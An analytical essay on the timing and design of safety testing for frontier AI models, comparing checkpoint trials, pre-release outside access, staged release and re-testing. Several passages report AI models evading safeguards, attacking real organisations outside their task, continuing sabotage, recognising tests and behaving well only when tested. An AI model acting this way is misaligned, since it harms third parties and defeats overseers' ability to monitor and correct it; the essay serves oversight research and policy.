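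OpenAI's team also prepared by holding practice runs in the weeks before launch and arranging for human testers in several cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the final tests found anything alarming, the company planned to release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Testing an earlier version can therefore warn a company of problems and also give it a model to release if the final one fails its tests.

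In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises complaints that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to see how far someone could misuse them, and that it sometimes tested checkpoints instead of the version it released. A former technical employee called this use of checkpoints bad practice.

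OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete sent questions for its article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

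Cutting testing time from months to days may matter less than it sounds, since a computer can run many more tests in a week than people can. The lack of fine-tuning is a more serious complaint, because fine-tuning can bring out skills that prompting does not. OpenAI's answer about checkpoints is plausible if the checkpoints were saved shortly before the end of training, but less so if long reinforcement learning followed. A company can check by running the same automated tests on the checkpoint and the final model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

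An unhurried test of a nearly finished model may be more informative than a rushed test of the final one. People who want earlier testing can reasonably object when a company tests a checkpoint without establishing how much the model changed afterwards, but they can't object to testing checkpoints in general.

### Who has the time?

Automated tests take few resources, so developers can repeat them often. Expert trials depend on a small number of qualified specialists, and testing a checkpoint leaves them less time for the finished model. A company can ease this conflict by saving the expert trials for a nearly finished version.

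Deadlines also affect the quality of testing. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulators or industry standards set a minimum time for testing before release. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is more sceptical of tying safety work to releases at all. In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, he argues that companies are usually in a rush to release a model, so anything that blocks the release comes under pressure to finish quickly. A regular reporting schedule avoids some of that pressure, but if it is the only requirement, a company could release a much stronger model shortly after one report and not assess it until the next.

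### Training a model to pass

A safety test may become less informative each time a developer adjusts the model and tests it again. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests it up to eight times, changing it after each failure without fixing the underlying problem, it has about a 57% chance of eventually passing (1 − 0.9⁸).

Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberate training on the test to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars controlled their emissions properly only during official tests. Developers can also train on the test by accident, when test questions end up in the training data. Even a developer that avoids both may favour training methods that happen to produce models that score well. Over time, this could select for models that behave well only during tests.

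The usual reply is to keep some tests secret and use them only for the final decision. In the example, a model that passed the repeated tests by luck would still have only a 10% chance of passing a fresh, independent one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) proposes that a test is different enough from one in the training data if the model would find it harder to spot the connection between the two than to solve the new test directly.

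The problem is worse for tests of propensity than for tests of capability. A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is, which is usually the safer mistake, whereas one that has learned to behave well on a particular set of safety tests looks safer than it is. Still, OpenAI found that when its long-running model improved on tests based on real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. This is some evidence that adjusting a model in response to tests can also improve its behaviour outside them.

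### Tests that do harm

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a dangerous-capability test could itself cause damage. They gave a mild example, in which the team that later became METR tested GPT-4 by having it write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In the hacking tests of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did much more harm by attacking real organisations. More frequent testing would give models more chances to cause such harm.

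Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that a test environment needs to be as secure as any other system that runs its models. It recommends checking every possible route to the internet before a test, watching the logs during it, and telling the model exactly which systems it may attack. But cutting off the internet can make the test less realistic.

Better containment slows research. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety work to the new environments first.

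OpenAI had already strengthened its monitoring of internal use. On 20 July it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. That same day, it found a link between its agents and the intrusion. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and large reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

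Avoiding tests wouldn't remove the danger, because a model can also get around restrictions during training or when staff use it. Starting early may even make testing safer. A weaker checkpoint can probably do less damage if it escapes, and an escape attempt may reveal a fault in the test environment before a stronger model can exploit it.

### Does safety depend on the setting?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

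One argument against relying on earlier testing is that the best defences are often outside the model, such as email filters. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may simply mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model is never shown. To make sure that a model couldn't write phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. A similar argument applies to biological weapons, since most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology.

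This objection is strongest against a company that treats a good test result as proof of safety, and weaker against capability tests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want red teams to give early warning of what attackers can do with the latest models, so that others have time to prepare. That requires testing early, though to help defenders rather than to certify the model.

They also want outsiders to lead this work. They argue that a developer would be better off not finding a skill it can't block, because it would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product. Anthropic's publication of Mythos Preview's hacking results shows that developers don't always act on this incentive.

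In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. Later evidence supports this view. OpenAI's agents attacked systems outside their task far less often when they had the instructions and software that customers get, so the setting had a large effect. But Mythos Preview wrote far more working exploits than Opus 4.6 under the same conditions, and that difference came from the model.

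### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Most likely to find | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run on an earlier checkpoint | Skills that are already strong, and faults in the test | Skills that appear late in training | Experts' time, and hundreds of thousands of dollars in GPT-4o's case |
| Tests before internal use | Skills that testers can draw out on demand | Rare behaviour and problems in long sessions | A delay before staff can use the model |
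| Review of training and test records | Behaviour that nobody thought to test for | Skills that the model had no reason to use | Computing, and staff to investigate warnings |
| Outside access before release | Mistakes in the company's own tests | Anything the company withholds or the schedule leaves out | Staff support, and a greater risk of leaks |
| Staged release | Problems in real use | Skills that the early users don't try | Slower sales, and some exposure |
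| Scheduled re-testing | Skills that come from new tools or prompts | Changes between tests | Continuing work on older models |

Automated tests before internal use probably give the most benefit for the effort, because they can measure a capability before anyone is exposed to it. They work well alongside reviews of training records, as long as warnings reach someone with the authority to stop a training run.

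Monitoring may become less effective as models get better at avoiding detection. The blogger TheZvi praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and publishing the details. But in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, TheZvi doesn't accept monitoring as a lasting answer if the models keep trying to escape.

Outside testers need enough time and freedom to be useful. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR acknowledged that it had relatively little time with o3 and used only simple scaffolds, and it expected that more effort would bring out higher scores. METR's 2026 pilot went further, giving it access to the models' unedited reasoning and private information about how companies used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove non-public details, and any of them could have left the pilot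 without the public finding out. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important enough, partly to preserve its working relationships.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, examines what happens, and then widens access. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2025) that relying on staged release could expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them. Keeping the first group small and watching it closely reduces this risk, but staged release doesn't work for a model with published weights.

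Ritika Verma and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, want staged release and live monitoring to become the main form of control, with regular decisions about whether a model may stay in use. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), they point out that models can often tell when someone is testing them. They also cite a test in which AISI started Mythos Preview partway through a task whose earlier steps had already moved towards sabotage. The model continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, although it had not started any unprompted in AISI's other tests. Starting a test partway through a task is therefore a quick way to find some problems that would otherwise take a long session to appear.

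Scheduled re-testing is the only proposal in the table designed to catch skills that new tools add after release. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing again before any update that could increase the risk, such as access to a new tool, and repeating the whole process for a heavily changed model. A fixed schedule can cover improvements that users make without telling the company. But the interval shouldn't be so short that testing crowds out better work, as Anthropic complained its three-month rule did.
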